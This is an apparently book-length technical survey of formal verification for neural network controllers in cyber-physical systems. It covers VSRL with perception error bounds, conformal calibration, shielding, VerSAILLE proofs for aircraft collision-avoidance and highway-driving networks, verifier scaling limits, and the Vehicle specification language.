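The slope sensor on Feng and colleagues' train is noisy, but it measures a quantity that appears in the proof. A camera returns pixels, which do not appear in any dL model. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car that must stop at a sign at position m. In the model, m is a given number, but a real car first has to find the sign in the image. VeriPhy's theorem assumes exact readings, and JSC's simulator gave the learner exact positions.

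A neural network can also learn to drive without using positions, by mapping each image directly to an action. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2021) presents Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL), a system that uses such a policy and extracts positions only for the safety check.

### From an image to a permitted action

A controller monitor and an object detector must be ready before learning starts. The monitor is derived from a dL model of the safety-relevant objects, and the detector is a neural network that finds those objects in an image. Hunt and colleagues trained the detector from one picture of each object and one background. A program pasted the objects onto the background at random positions and angles, so the correct answer was known for every training image.

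Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) give the details in a preprint of the same title. The detector divides the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and estimates the probability that each block contains the centre of an object of a given type. It reports an object where this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring block has a higher one.

Each learning step then runs as follows:

1. The policy receives the image s and proposes an action a.
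2. The detector turns s into ψ(s), a list of objects and their positions. Separate sensors supply the agent's speed and heading.
3. The controller monitor checks a against ψ(s).
4. If a passes, the agent carries it out. If not, VSRL picks one of the actions that do pass, each with equal probability.
5. The learner receives the reward and the next image, and updates the policy.

The detector needs to recognise only the objects that matter for safety. In one test, the agent collects Xs and avoids Os. The detector finds the agent and the Os, while the policy learns from the raw image that Xs are worth collecting. An earlier system, FOSSIL, took the same approach in the Atari game Road Runner. It located the car and the coyote by comparing the image with stored templates, and left the policy to learn about the bird seed from the image.

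### The safety theorem and its assumptions

VSRL's safety theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every safety-relevant object within a distance ε of its true position.
2. The initial states are safe, and every state that the agent can reach by safe actions offers at least one safe action.
3. The plant model includes every safety-relevant motion that can occur.
4. The controller model includes every effect that the agent's actions can have.

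The proof uses JSC's induction with the detected state ψ(s) in place of the true one, so its conclusion is also about the detected state. The model therefore needs a margin to protect the real objects. In Hunt and colleagues' introductory example, a moving point must keep a detected gap of more than ε to an obstacle, and the perception error for each position is at most ε/2. Even if both positions are off by ε/2, the true gap stays above zero.

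Besides a small detection error, the formal version of the theorem requires that the plant model be able to move from each detected state to the next. If a stationary robot's detected position shifts by a centimetre between two images, the error may be well within ε, but a model of a stationary robot cannot produce the shift, so the theorem does not apply. The second assumption is also fragile, because if the robot has just enough room to stop and the next image shows the obstacle slightly too close, the monitor may reject even full braking.

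Designers can fix both problems by always permitting full braking, as the corridor robot always permits stopping, and by subtracting the largest possible error from the detected gap before permitting any other action. Every accepted action is then safe for the true gap, and the induction can use the true positions.

The first assumption, that the detector's errors stay within ε, remains. Hunt and colleagues call it strong because no method can verify it and there is no compelling evidence that bounded errors cover all the ways detectors fail. They defend it by arguing that slight misplacement is one of the most common failures, and that nobody can guarantee safety without some assumption about the detector.

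### Why the learner can ignore the restriction

VSRL leaves the learning algorithm as it is and changes the environment so that attempting an unsafe action has the same effect as choosing a safe one at random. Suppose a policy accelerates with probability 0.5, holds its speed with 0.3 and brakes with 0.2, and the monitor rejects acceleration. VSRL splits the 0.5 equally between the other two actions, so the agent holds its speed with probability 0.55 and brakes with 0.45.

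Hunt and colleagues prove that every policy in the changed environment behaves like some safe policy in the original, with the same probabilities and expected rewards, and that every safe policy behaves the same in both. An optimal policy in the changed environment is therefore optimal among the safe policies of the original, so the learner can treat a problem with safety constraints as an ordinary one without them.

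"Safe" here means that the monitor accepts the action, so a narrow control envelope still reduces reward. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the optimum. When Fulton and colleagues tried FOSSIL with a penalty for each rejected attempt, the penalty lowered performance and did not steer the agent away from unsafe states.

### Four simulated environments

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method for training neural network policies. VSRL also used PPO as its learner, so the two differed only in the safety check. The table shows the median final reward and median number of unsafe actions over at least four training runs.

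| Environment | PPO: reward | VSRL: reward | PPO: unsafe actions | VSRL: unsafe actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collect Xs, avoid Os | 10 | 14.5 | 14,108 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

Reward improved most clearly in cruise control. The advantage on Xs and Os is less certain because the preprint reported a reward of 10.5 for both methods. Both learners performed poorly on the last two tasks.

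The cleaning task was meant to give the agent an incentive to hit obstacles. When it hits one, the obstacle disappears and new messes appear, which the agent can clean up for more reward. VSRL never hit an obstacle. But PPO ended with a slightly lower reward than VSRL, so collisions do not seem to have increased the total reward, and the test gives little evidence of how VSRL performs when they do.

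The only baseline was unconstrained PPO. A method that penalises or bounds violations, such as the CPO algorithm in Anderson and colleagues' tests, would have been harder to beat. The images were simple two-dimensional drawings, and the detector had trained on pictures of the same objects. The zero violation counts show that the monitor works when detection is easy, but provide almost no evidence that it would work with a camera on a road.

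### When the detector is wrong

Suppose a robot drives towards an obstacle at speed v, with maximum braking B and a control cycle of T seconds. The monitor permits an acceleration a ≥ 0 only if the detected gap, reduced by the error bound ε, exceeds the familiar stopping distance:

`detected gap − ε  >  vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B`

With v = 1 m/s, a = 1 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the right side is about 41 cm. If the designers assume the detector is accurate to within 2 cm, the monitor permits acceleration at any detected gap above 43 cm.

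The obstacle is 39 cm away, but the detector places it at 44 cm, so the monitor accepts the acceleration. One cycle later the true gap is 28.5 cm and the robot needs 30 cm to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.26 m/s despite full braking. If it had braked at once, it would have stopped with 14 cm to spare. The monitor was correct, but the position it received was wrong. With ε = 5 cm, the monitor would have rejected the acceleration.

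A missed obstacle is worse. If the detector's estimate for the obstacle falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the obstacle drops off the list. The monitor checks an action against each obstacle on the list, so when the list is empty, every action passes, regardless of the distance or the value of ε. Missing the obstacle in one image is enough to cause the same collision at 39 cm, but does no harm at two metres if the detector finds the obstacle again in the next few images.

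A check across several images could catch brief detection failures, because a real obstacle does not vanish or jump. Fulton and colleagues say a specification for a vision system should include object permanence and physical plausibility, among other properties. VSRL has no such check, since it uses only the controller monitor and not JSC's model monitor. Even a model monitor would not help with an obstacle that the detector misses in every image.

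### Bounding the perception error from data

More recent work tries to justify the error bound or do without it, but Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) take it as given in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They treat the controller, the camera and the position estimate as one system, and compute a set containing every starting state from which some sequence of errors within the bound leads to failure within a limited time. They apply this method to a taxiing aircraft that steers by a wing-mounted camera and to a rover with a neural network controller.

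Conformal prediction can derive a bound on the detector's error from data. For example, an engineer runs the detector on 999 images with known object positions and sorts the errors by size. With a probability of at least 99%, the error on a new image is no larger than the 990th smallest of these. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it does assume that the new image and the old ones are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely.

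The method can also account for missed obstacles by counting each miss as an infinite error. The bound is then infinite if misses are too frequent. For a sensor like the GoPiGo3's laser, which misses about 6% of the time, no finite bound could have 99% confidence.

High confidence over a long run requires a lot of data. If a run has 100 images and its designers allow a total error probability of 1%, an equal split allows 0.01% per image. A finite bound at that level requires at least 9,999 calibration images. Feng and colleagues' aircraft simulation allows a total error probability of 10⁻⁷, which would require almost ten million calibration examples even if the run had only one image.

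*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gets tighter bounds by calibrating on whole trajectories and dividing the state space into regions, each with its own bound. For example, a car's camera may blur at high speed, but this need not loosen the bound at low speed. The method then computes every state the system could reach if the errors stay within these bounds. In tests on a simulated car that uses camera images to climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner, the sets of reachable states were much smaller than with bounds that vary only over time. The guarantee requires known dynamics, a fixed controller and starting states drawn independently from one distribution. It holds for a random run with the chosen probability, not for every run.

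Controllers can use such bounds while they run. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges each detected obstacle by a calibrated factor, which plays the same role as ε in VSRL. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) calibrates separately for each category of position, because a robot that follows another by camera makes larger errors when the leader is near the edge of the image.

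### A changing policy changes the data

A learning agent easily breaks exchangeability, because a new policy changes where it goes. Suppose a detector errs on 0.1% of images in the middle of a taxiway and on 20% near the edge. If 5% of the calibration images come from near the edge, the overall calibration error rate is about 1.1%. If the agent later learns a policy that keeps it near the edge half the time, the error rate rises to about 10%, although the detector has not changed.

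Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues ran into this problem in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025). Their detector returns a set of possible states, and their shield permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. They had hoped to prove that each permitted action is safe with a chosen probability. But the calibration data come from an agent that acts at random, and the shield changes which states the agent visits. They suggest recalibrating on data collected with the shield in place, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

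The shield was tested on a simulated taxiing task with 15 possible states, using a small robot in place of the aircraft. Failures were generally less likely than with a simpler shield that used only the detector's single best estimate. At a 95% confidence level, the agent also completed more runs. Raising the level to 99% or 99.5% reduced failures further, but it enlarged the sets of possible states. Often no action was safe in every state in the set, so the agent got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield.

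In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) estimate the detector's error rates separately for each true state, so the rates don't depend on how often the policy takes the agent to the edge of the taxiway. Each rate gets a confidence interval, which is wide when data are scarce. For instance, if the detector makes no errors on 100 images from one state, its true error rate there could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence. The shield tracks every probability distribution over the true state that fits the intervals and the observations so far, and permits an action only if it is sufficiently likely to be safe under all of these distributions.

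The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and assumes known dynamics, a finite set of states, and error rates that stay within the intervals after deployment. New weather or a dirty lens could push the rates outside those intervals. The method also needs a lot of computation. The version with the guarantee works only on the smaller test problems, and a faster version based on sampling has no such guarantee.

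### Modelling the camera itself

Another approach puts a model of the perception system into the proof. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception contract as a simpler model that should include everything the real detector might report in a given situation. Researchers have used such contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane. They can only test whether the real detector satisfies the contract, so the proof still depends on a sample of images.

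Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, model the images instead. They train a network to generate the image the camera would see in each state, with adjustable inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. A verifier can then analyse this network together with the one that brakes the car, covering all the images generated within a range of conditions. On an emergency braking problem with colour images, which nobody had verified before, their procedure either proved safety or found a failure in regions covering over 80% of the state space. These results apply to the real car only as far as the generated images match what its camera sees. The proof doesn't cover kinds of obstacles that the image model never generates, just as VSRL's list of objects omits any obstacle its detector misses.

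## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving a neural network safe in advance

The monitors and shields described so far check each of a controller's actions while the machine runs. Engineers can instead prove, before deployment, that a finished network never chooses an action outside the control envelope. The machine then needs no controller monitor and no fallback for rejected actions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method for this, VerSAILLE, and reports tests on networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

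### Why a proof about the network alone is not enough

A network verifier is a program that proves statements about a network's outputs for every input in a region, whereas a test covers one input at a time. For example, it might prove that a driving network always brakes when the gap ahead is under 20 metres. This does not show that the car is safe, because the verifier does not analyse the car's motion, which determines whether 20 metres is enough.

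Closed-loop tools also model the machine's physics. They compute every state the machine could reach under the network's control, but only for a limited time. If a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, and its brakes can reduce the closing speed by only 1 m/s every second, it needs 50 metres to avoid a collision. A crash is therefore inevitable, but an analysis of the next three seconds would not find it. A longer analysis takes more computation, and its approximation errors build up. These tools have become much faster. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) run such computations on graphics processors, for systems with up to 72 dimensions, quickly enough to replan a robot's movements as it works, though the guarantees still cover only a finite period.

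The dL proof accounts for the physics and shows that the control envelope is safe for unlimited time. VerSAILLE therefore uses the network verifier only to show that the network stays inside the envelope.

### From a control envelope to a question about a network

VerSAILLE starts from a proved formula `init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe` with a loop invariant J. ModelPlex derives the controller monitor, `ctrlMon`, as before. Instead of evaluating it for one decision at a time, VerSAILLE asks a network verifier whether any input at all satisfies

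`J ∧ ¬ctrlMon`

when the new values in `ctrlMon` are the network's outputs for that input. The condition J restricts the search to states in which the safety proof applies. What the network would do after a collision, for example, makes no difference.

If no such input exists, then the formula

`init → [(g; plant)*] safe`

is valid, where g is a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network. Teuber and colleagues construct g by assigning arbitrary values to the outputs and then testing that they are the values the network computes. The proof is the same induction as for JSC, because the network's decision satisfies `ctrlMon` whenever J is true. The guarantee therefore has no time limit.

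The introductory car of Prebet and colleagues, whose monitor requires its position p and new velocity v⁺ to satisfy p + Tv⁺ > 0, is small enough to check by hand. Let T be half a second. The simplest useful network for this car contains one ReLU, a unit that passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one by zero:

`v⁺ = max(0, 1 − p) − 1`

If p is below 1, the unit is on and the velocity is −p, so the car covers at most half the remaining distance before its next decision. If p is 1 or more, the unit is off and the velocity is −1, so the car ends the cycle at 0.5 or higher. No positive p violates the monitor, and the car never reaches zero. If training had produced 0.4 in place of the first 1, the velocity at p = 0.3 would be −0.9, and half a second later the car would be at −0.15. The verifier would report a violation for every p up to 0.5.

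The theorem also covers networks with smooth units such as the sigmoid, although the software handles only ReLUs. The theorem assumes that the verifier's answer is correct and that the network's arithmetic is exact. Designers may limit the proof to the range of values on which they trained the network. VerSAILLE does this by adding a test to the plant model, so the guarantee no longer applies if the real machine leaves that range.

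### How Mosaic handles curved conditions

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions with a simple logical structure. Safety conditions for moving machines usually contain squares, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, and they combine many cases with "and" and "or". Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote Mosaic, a procedure that breaks such a condition into questions an ordinary verifier can answer. It has three main steps:

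1. Mosaic bounds each curve by straight lines. In a cruise control model with a braking rate of 100, the invariant requires a gap r of at least s²/200 at closing speed s. The line r = 0.5s − 12.5 touches this curve at s = 50 and lies below it everywhere else. Every state in the invariant is therefore above the line, so replacing the curve by the line loses no real counterexample. It does add some states that the invariant excludes. At s = 70, a gap of 23 is above the line although the invariant requires 24.5.
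2. Mosaic splits the input space into regions that do not overlap, then collects all the unsafe outputs for each region into one query. If three input regions have seven unsafe combinations between them, the verifier receives three queries instead of seven and analyses each region only once.
3. Mosaic checks each apparent counterexample exactly. Around any single input there is a region in which every ReLU stays either on or off, and there the whole network reduces to one linear formula. An arithmetic solver can combine that formula with the original curved conditions. The only unknowns are the network's inputs, so the size of the network no longer affects this check.

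The last step makes Mosaic complete for piecewise-linear networks, meaning that it reports a violation if and only if one exists in the range under study.

For one of the aircraft networks, writing out every combination that logic alone permits could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic produced 19,000. Most of the reduction comes from discarding combinations that are arithmetically impossible, such as a height both above 500 and below 300 feet. This left about 67,000 combinations, which Mosaic grouped by input region into 19,000 queries.

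Teuber and colleagues first tried their tool, N³V, on cruise control. A network with 256 ReLUs chose an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs, and some of those actions led to crashes. The researchers trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where N³V had found violations, and repeated this once. N³V then proved the network safe in about two minutes, except at gaps below 0.08 units with little relative motion, where a simple emergency brake can take over. Six general-purpose solvers tried on the same question ran out of memory, gave no definite answer or exceeded a 12-hour limit.

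Only one of four closed-loop tools proved anything about this problem. It took 711 seconds to prove safety for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states. Teuber and colleagues also tried to use that tool to get a guarantee with no time limit, by proving that the car never leaves the invariant. The tool could not represent the invariant's curved edge, so they left out the states closest to it, where mistakes are most likely. With one choice of settings, the tool reported the original network as safe, even though that network was known to cause crashes.

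### The proved envelope for ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system in Feng and colleagues' simulation. It advises a pilot to climb, to descend or to avoid one of the two, but never to turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The system chooses its advice from a huge table of scores. Neural networks can store such a strategy much more compactly, but nobody can tell what a network will advise by reading its weights.

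Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved the envelope that VerSAILLE uses. In their basic model the aircraft approach head-on. Let r be the horizontal distance, c the closing speed, h the other aircraft's height relative to the pilot's own, and v the pilot's vertical speed. An advisory consists of a direction w, which is 1 for up and −1 for down, and a target vertical speed u. If the other aircraft flies level, the model is:

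```
keep   ≡  ?true
new    ≡  (w := −1 ∪ w := 1); u := *; ?Safe
pilot  ≡  a := *
plant  ≡  r′ = −c, h′ = −v, v′ = a  &  (wv ≥ wu ∨ wa ≥ b)
```

The whole system is `((keep ∪ new); pilot; plant)*`. Each cycle either keeps the current advisory or issues a new one that passes the test `Safe`. The pilot may choose any acceleration, but the domain of the motion requires the aircraft either to have reached the target speed or to accelerate towards it at a rate of at least b. The theorem states that if the first advisory also satisfies `Safe`, no near-collision ever occurs.

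To define `Safe` for a climb, consider the most sluggish response the model allows, which is to accelerate upwards at exactly b until the vertical speed reaches u and then hold that speed. Let H(t) be the height this gains in t seconds. The real aircraft will be at that height or above it, so the advisory is safe if, for every t ≥ 0,

`|r − ct| > 500  ∨  h < H(t) − 100`

For example, suppose a pilot in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The other aircraft is 4,000 feet away and closing at 200 feet per second, so it comes within 500 feet after 17.5 seconds. If b is a quarter of gravity, the pilot has climbed at least 399 feet by then. The advisory is safe if the other aircraft is less than 299 feet above the pilot's starting height, but the model does not guarantee safety at 350 feet.

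A network verifier cannot work with a condition that must hold for every t. Jeannin and colleagues derived a formula without "every t" by tracing the edge of the safe region case by case, and proved in KeYmaera X that the two formulas are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) revisits this replacement as an example of rewriting a model while preserving its safety proof. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original work took hundreds of hours of human interaction, and introduces a method that generates the explicit formula automatically.

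Jeannin and colleagues also compared their conditions with a development version of the real ACAS X table, at all 648 billion states for which it stores scores. In one encounter, the aircraft were 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The other aircraft was 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the pilot was climbing at 33 feet per second. If both had continued, they would have reached the same height while still about 1,900 feet apart. The table advised the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levelled off at once, gaining only another 68 feet, the aircraft would be about 32 feet apart vertically at their closest point. The ACAS X team had independently found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

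Many other violations were less serious. The basic condition requires an advisory to remain safe even if the pilot follows it forever, but ACAS X often gives mild advice first and strengthens it later. About 15 billion advisories violated this condition from states where the system had previously given no advice. Jeannin and colleagues then proved a more permissive condition, which also accepts an advisory if later advice can still prevent a near-collision. Between 32 million and 899 million violations of that condition remained, depending on how the pilot was assumed to react.

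### Two safe networks and six unsafe ones

Teuber and colleagues analysed networks that Julian and colleagues had trained for vertical collision avoidance. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has six layers of 45 ReLUs. The analysis covered every height difference up to 8,000 feet, every vertical speed of the pilot's aircraft up to 100 feet per second, and every time from 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision, with the other aircraft always flying level.

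| Previous advisory | Result | Full analysis | Regions with violations | First violation found after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 | 0.04 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 | 0.08 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 | 0.97 h |
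| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 | 0.36 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 | 1.39 h |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 | 0.53 h |

Mosaic needed its exact check to prove the "do not climb" network safe, because with straight-line bounds alone the verifier reported violations that did not exist.

One of the real violations is a late reversal. The pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, but the network then advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. Six seconds later, the aircraft have a near-collision that better advice would have avoided. For a rough calculation, suppose the aircraft is climbing at 25 feet per second and the pilot responds at once with the required acceleration of a third of gravity. The aircraft keeps rising for 2.3 seconds, returns to its starting height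 after 4.7 seconds, and is about 33 feet below that height after six. If it had kept climbing, it would have gained 150 feet. If another aircraft were flying level 50 feet below the starting height, the reversal would leave 17 feet between them, compared with 200 feet if the climb had continued.

The number of regions is a poor measure of how dangerous a network is. Regions differ in size, and the analysis used the basic condition, so later advice might correct some of the violations. However, Teuber and colleagues confirmed several of them as concrete near-collisions.

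The two "safe" results are also limited to head-on encounters in which the pilot responds immediately. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, a partial search found violations in these two networks as well. The analysis also left out the output "clear of conflict", which lets the pilot fly in any way and so has no safe region in the basic model. A network that outputs "clear of conflict" when it should warn the pilot would therefore pass. Once a safe network issues a new advisory, a different network makes the next decision, and six of the eight are unsafe, so the eight networks together have no guarantee for unlimited time.

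### A neural driver on the highway

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to a car following another in one highway lane. Their model is more demanding than JSC's cruise control because the front car may brake or accelerate at any moment. The invariant requires that the follower could stop behind the front car even if the front car braked as hard as possible and the follower had only its weakest guaranteed braking. For instance, if both drive at 30 m/s and these rates are 8 and 5 m/s², the front car stops after about 56 metres and the follower after 90, so the gap between them must exceed 34 metres. KeYmaera X checked each of the main safety proofs in under half a minute.

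The networks came from highway-env, a popular driving simulator whose default settings did not match the written specification. The "brake" action only lowered the car's target speed by one step. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would lower its target to 15 m/s and still speed up. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network whose three actions directly made the car brake, hold its speed or accelerate.

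N³V took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions in which this network violated the monitor. Simulations starting from those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Braking could have prevented all 538 crashes in ordinary traffic. The simulated drivers rarely brake hard, so the network had few examples of hard braking to learn from.

The researchers then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, in traffic that often braked suddenly. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car. N³V still found 11,059 regions with violations, and simulations started from them produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. In 221 of these simulations, the car would have crashed even if it had braked at once, which the dL proof rules out. These impossible crashes occurred because the simulator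 calculated the motion in steps that were too coarse. They disappeared with finer steps, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

Random tests missed a similar weakness in an airship that Teuber and colleagues trained to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without crashing, yet N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. A crash required a particular sequence of gusts that random wind almost never produces.

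### Advance proof compared with runtime checks

Neither highway network could be proved safe, but runtime checks made the first one usable. Prebet and colleagues tested it in 1,000 runs in which the car ahead braked hard and the controlled car had weak brakes. Every run began in a state from which the controlled car could still avoid a crash. The network alone crashed in 996 runs. With either a VeriPhy-style monitor or a JSC shield, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The monitor was a Python program without VeriPhy's verified compilation. The shield was also modified, to check only whether the car was still in the invariant, because the simulator departed from the model so often that JSC's usual model monitor would have switched the protection off most of the time.

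Runtime checks suit most learned controllers better than advance proofs do. They work with networks of any size, including networks that are still learning, and each check takes a fraction of a control cycle. An advance proof applies to one finished network. If the weights change, engineers must repeat the network analysis but not the dL proof.

The case for proving a network safe in advance is strongest when its decisions are hard to override, either because the machine has no obvious fallback or because switching to one suddenly could be disruptive. The analysis also finds every region of unsafe behaviour while engineers can still retrain the network, whereas a monitor detects unsafe states only as the machine reaches them. The cruise control network combines the two approaches, with a proof for nearly all states and an emergency brake for the rest.

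An advance proof replaces only the controller monitor. It assumes the plant behaves as modelled, so a car with worn brakes could crash even though its network passed every check. Detecting such a change still requires a model monitor or plant monitor on the running machine.

### How large a network can be

Each ReLU is either on or off, and if the limits on the input don't determine which, an exact verifier may have to consider both cases. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives the worst-case amount of computation as proportional to 2ⁿ, where n is the number of undecided ReLUs. Determining the state of ten more ReLUs in advance divides that amount by 1,024.

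This is why claims about the size of verified networks vary so widely. Many verifiers prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular input do not change the output's category. Within such a small region, most ReLUs stay either on or off. Some local verifiers handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) places the practical limit of network verification in general at a few million neurons. A safety proof for a controller must cover its whole input range, over which far more ReLUs can switch. In 2024 Teuber and colleagues considered their 270 ReLUs to be at the frontier for such properties. Comparable work on whole-input properties had reached about 100 ReLUs, and other methods with guarantees for unlimited time had reached about 30.

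In 2026 exact proofs over a whole input range still appear to be limited to networks of roughly this size. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that mixed-integer programming, a standard exact method, scales poorly to large networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies global robustness, meaning that similar inputs anywhere in the range lead to similar outputs. Its method compares two copies of the network and repeatedly splits the problem according to the difference between corresponding units. The method solved more of the paper's 817 test problems than earlier methods did, but it is approximate and can fail to prove a true property. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads the work over several processors, but in the worst case doubling the hardware compensates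 for only one more undecided unit.

The number of inputs is a separate limit, because the worst-case computation in Mosaic's exact check grows doubly exponentially with it. Cruise control has two inputs and the level-flight encounters vary in three, while a network that steers directly from a camera image has thousands.

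## Combining neural network proofs and physics proofs in one prover

VerSAILLE needs proofs from two separate tools. KeYmaera X proves that the control envelope is safe, and a network verifier proves that the network stays inside it. The theorem that combines these proofs was proved on paper, so no program checks that both tools worked on the same question about the same network. If they didn't, an engineer could have two correct proofs and still deploy an unsafe controller.

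### How the two proofs can fail to fit

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes several such mismatches. Most verifiers read the network in the ONNX format and the question about it in the VNN-LIB format. In 2025 neither format had a formally defined meaning. The ONNX documentation explained convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in one sentence. VNN-LIB could only express questions about whether some input meets a list of conditions. To prove that a car always brakes, a user had to ask whether there is an input on which it does not brake, and a user who got that negation wrong would prove a different statement.

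Input scaling is another source of error. Suppose a network receives each sensor reading x as (x + 4)/8, so a reading of 2 becomes 0.75. If the engineer gives the verifier the condition from the physics proof without rescaling it, the verifier treats the input 0.75 as a reading of 0.75 and checks the network's response against the wrong position. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

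The verifier may also be wrong. Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed, and attackers can exploit their bugs and rounding errors to obtain false proofs, as Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) note in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*.

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with real numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations, so (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ is 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) is 1. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in different orders, and an ONNX file does not fix the order. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one group that found floating-point counterexamples to properties a verifier had proved, and another that built networks with backdoors that an analysis over the real numbers cannot detect.

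### One specification for the verifier and the prover

Vehicle, a small language for stating conditions on networks, addresses the first two problems. The user writes the condition once, including the scaling, and Vehicle translates it for every other tool. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, connected Vehicle to four general theorem provers. Their method splits the safety claim about a network N into two parts:

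```
1.  N satisfies the condition ψ
2.  for every function f, if f satisfies ψ,
    then the system with f as its controller is safe
```

A network verifier proves the properties of the neural network, and a theorem prover proves the properties of the physical system. The theorem prover never has to represent the network, which may have millions of parameters.

Their introductory example is a car that a crosswind pushes sideways. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. If s is the latest reading and s₀ the one before, the network returns a change c in the car's sideways velocity. The condition ψ is

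`|s| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |s₀| ≤ 3.25  →  |c + 2s − s₀| < 1.25`

A short calculation explains these numbers. In each step, the car moves by its velocity plus the wind. If p₀ and p are its last two positions, its next position is 2p − p₀ + c plus the change in the wind. Choosing c = −2s + s₀ would cancel the first two terms except for sensor errors, which add up to at most 0.75. The network may deviate from this choice by less than 1.25, and the change in the wind adds at most 1. The car therefore stays less than 3 units from the centre of the road. Its next reading is below 3.25, so ψ applies again in the next step and, by induction, the bound holds for a drive of any length.

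Vehicle uses the same specification to generate a loss function, a set of queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a file for the theorem prover. The loss function measures how far the network is from satisfying ψ, and training can reduce it. In the theorem prover file, the network appears as an unknown function and ψ as a fact about it. For Agda and Rocq (the new name of Coq), Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file that Marabou checked, so that the prover can detect a changed file without repeating the verification.

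Writing this file is difficult partly because many provers distinguish a test, which they can compute, from a proposition, which needs a proof. The comparison in "if x ≤ 0" is a test, but a statement about all inputs to an unknown network can only be a proposition. Vehicle's users don't make this distinction, so its compiler infers from context which one each expression must be.

| Prover | Lines in the prover for tensors | Other lines in the prover | Lines in Vehicle's compiler |
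| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agda | 192 | 204 | 772 |
| Rocq | 939 | 219 | 720 |
| Isabelle/HOL | 783 (already existed) | 178 | 981 |
| Imandra | 1,055 | 684 | 862 |

Vehicle's links to training software and verifiers take about 64,000 lines of code, so adding a prover takes comparatively little work. Daggitt and colleagues proved the crosswind theorem in all four provers. The provers differ more in their mathematics libraries. Agda has no standard real numbers, so Vehicle substitutes fractions, and Imandra has no exponentials or derivatives. The main case study needs both, so Daggitt and colleagues used Rocq for it.

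### A drug-dosing device, from specification to theorem

The device gives repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network computes each dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The theorem should show that the concentration never exceeds a limit L.

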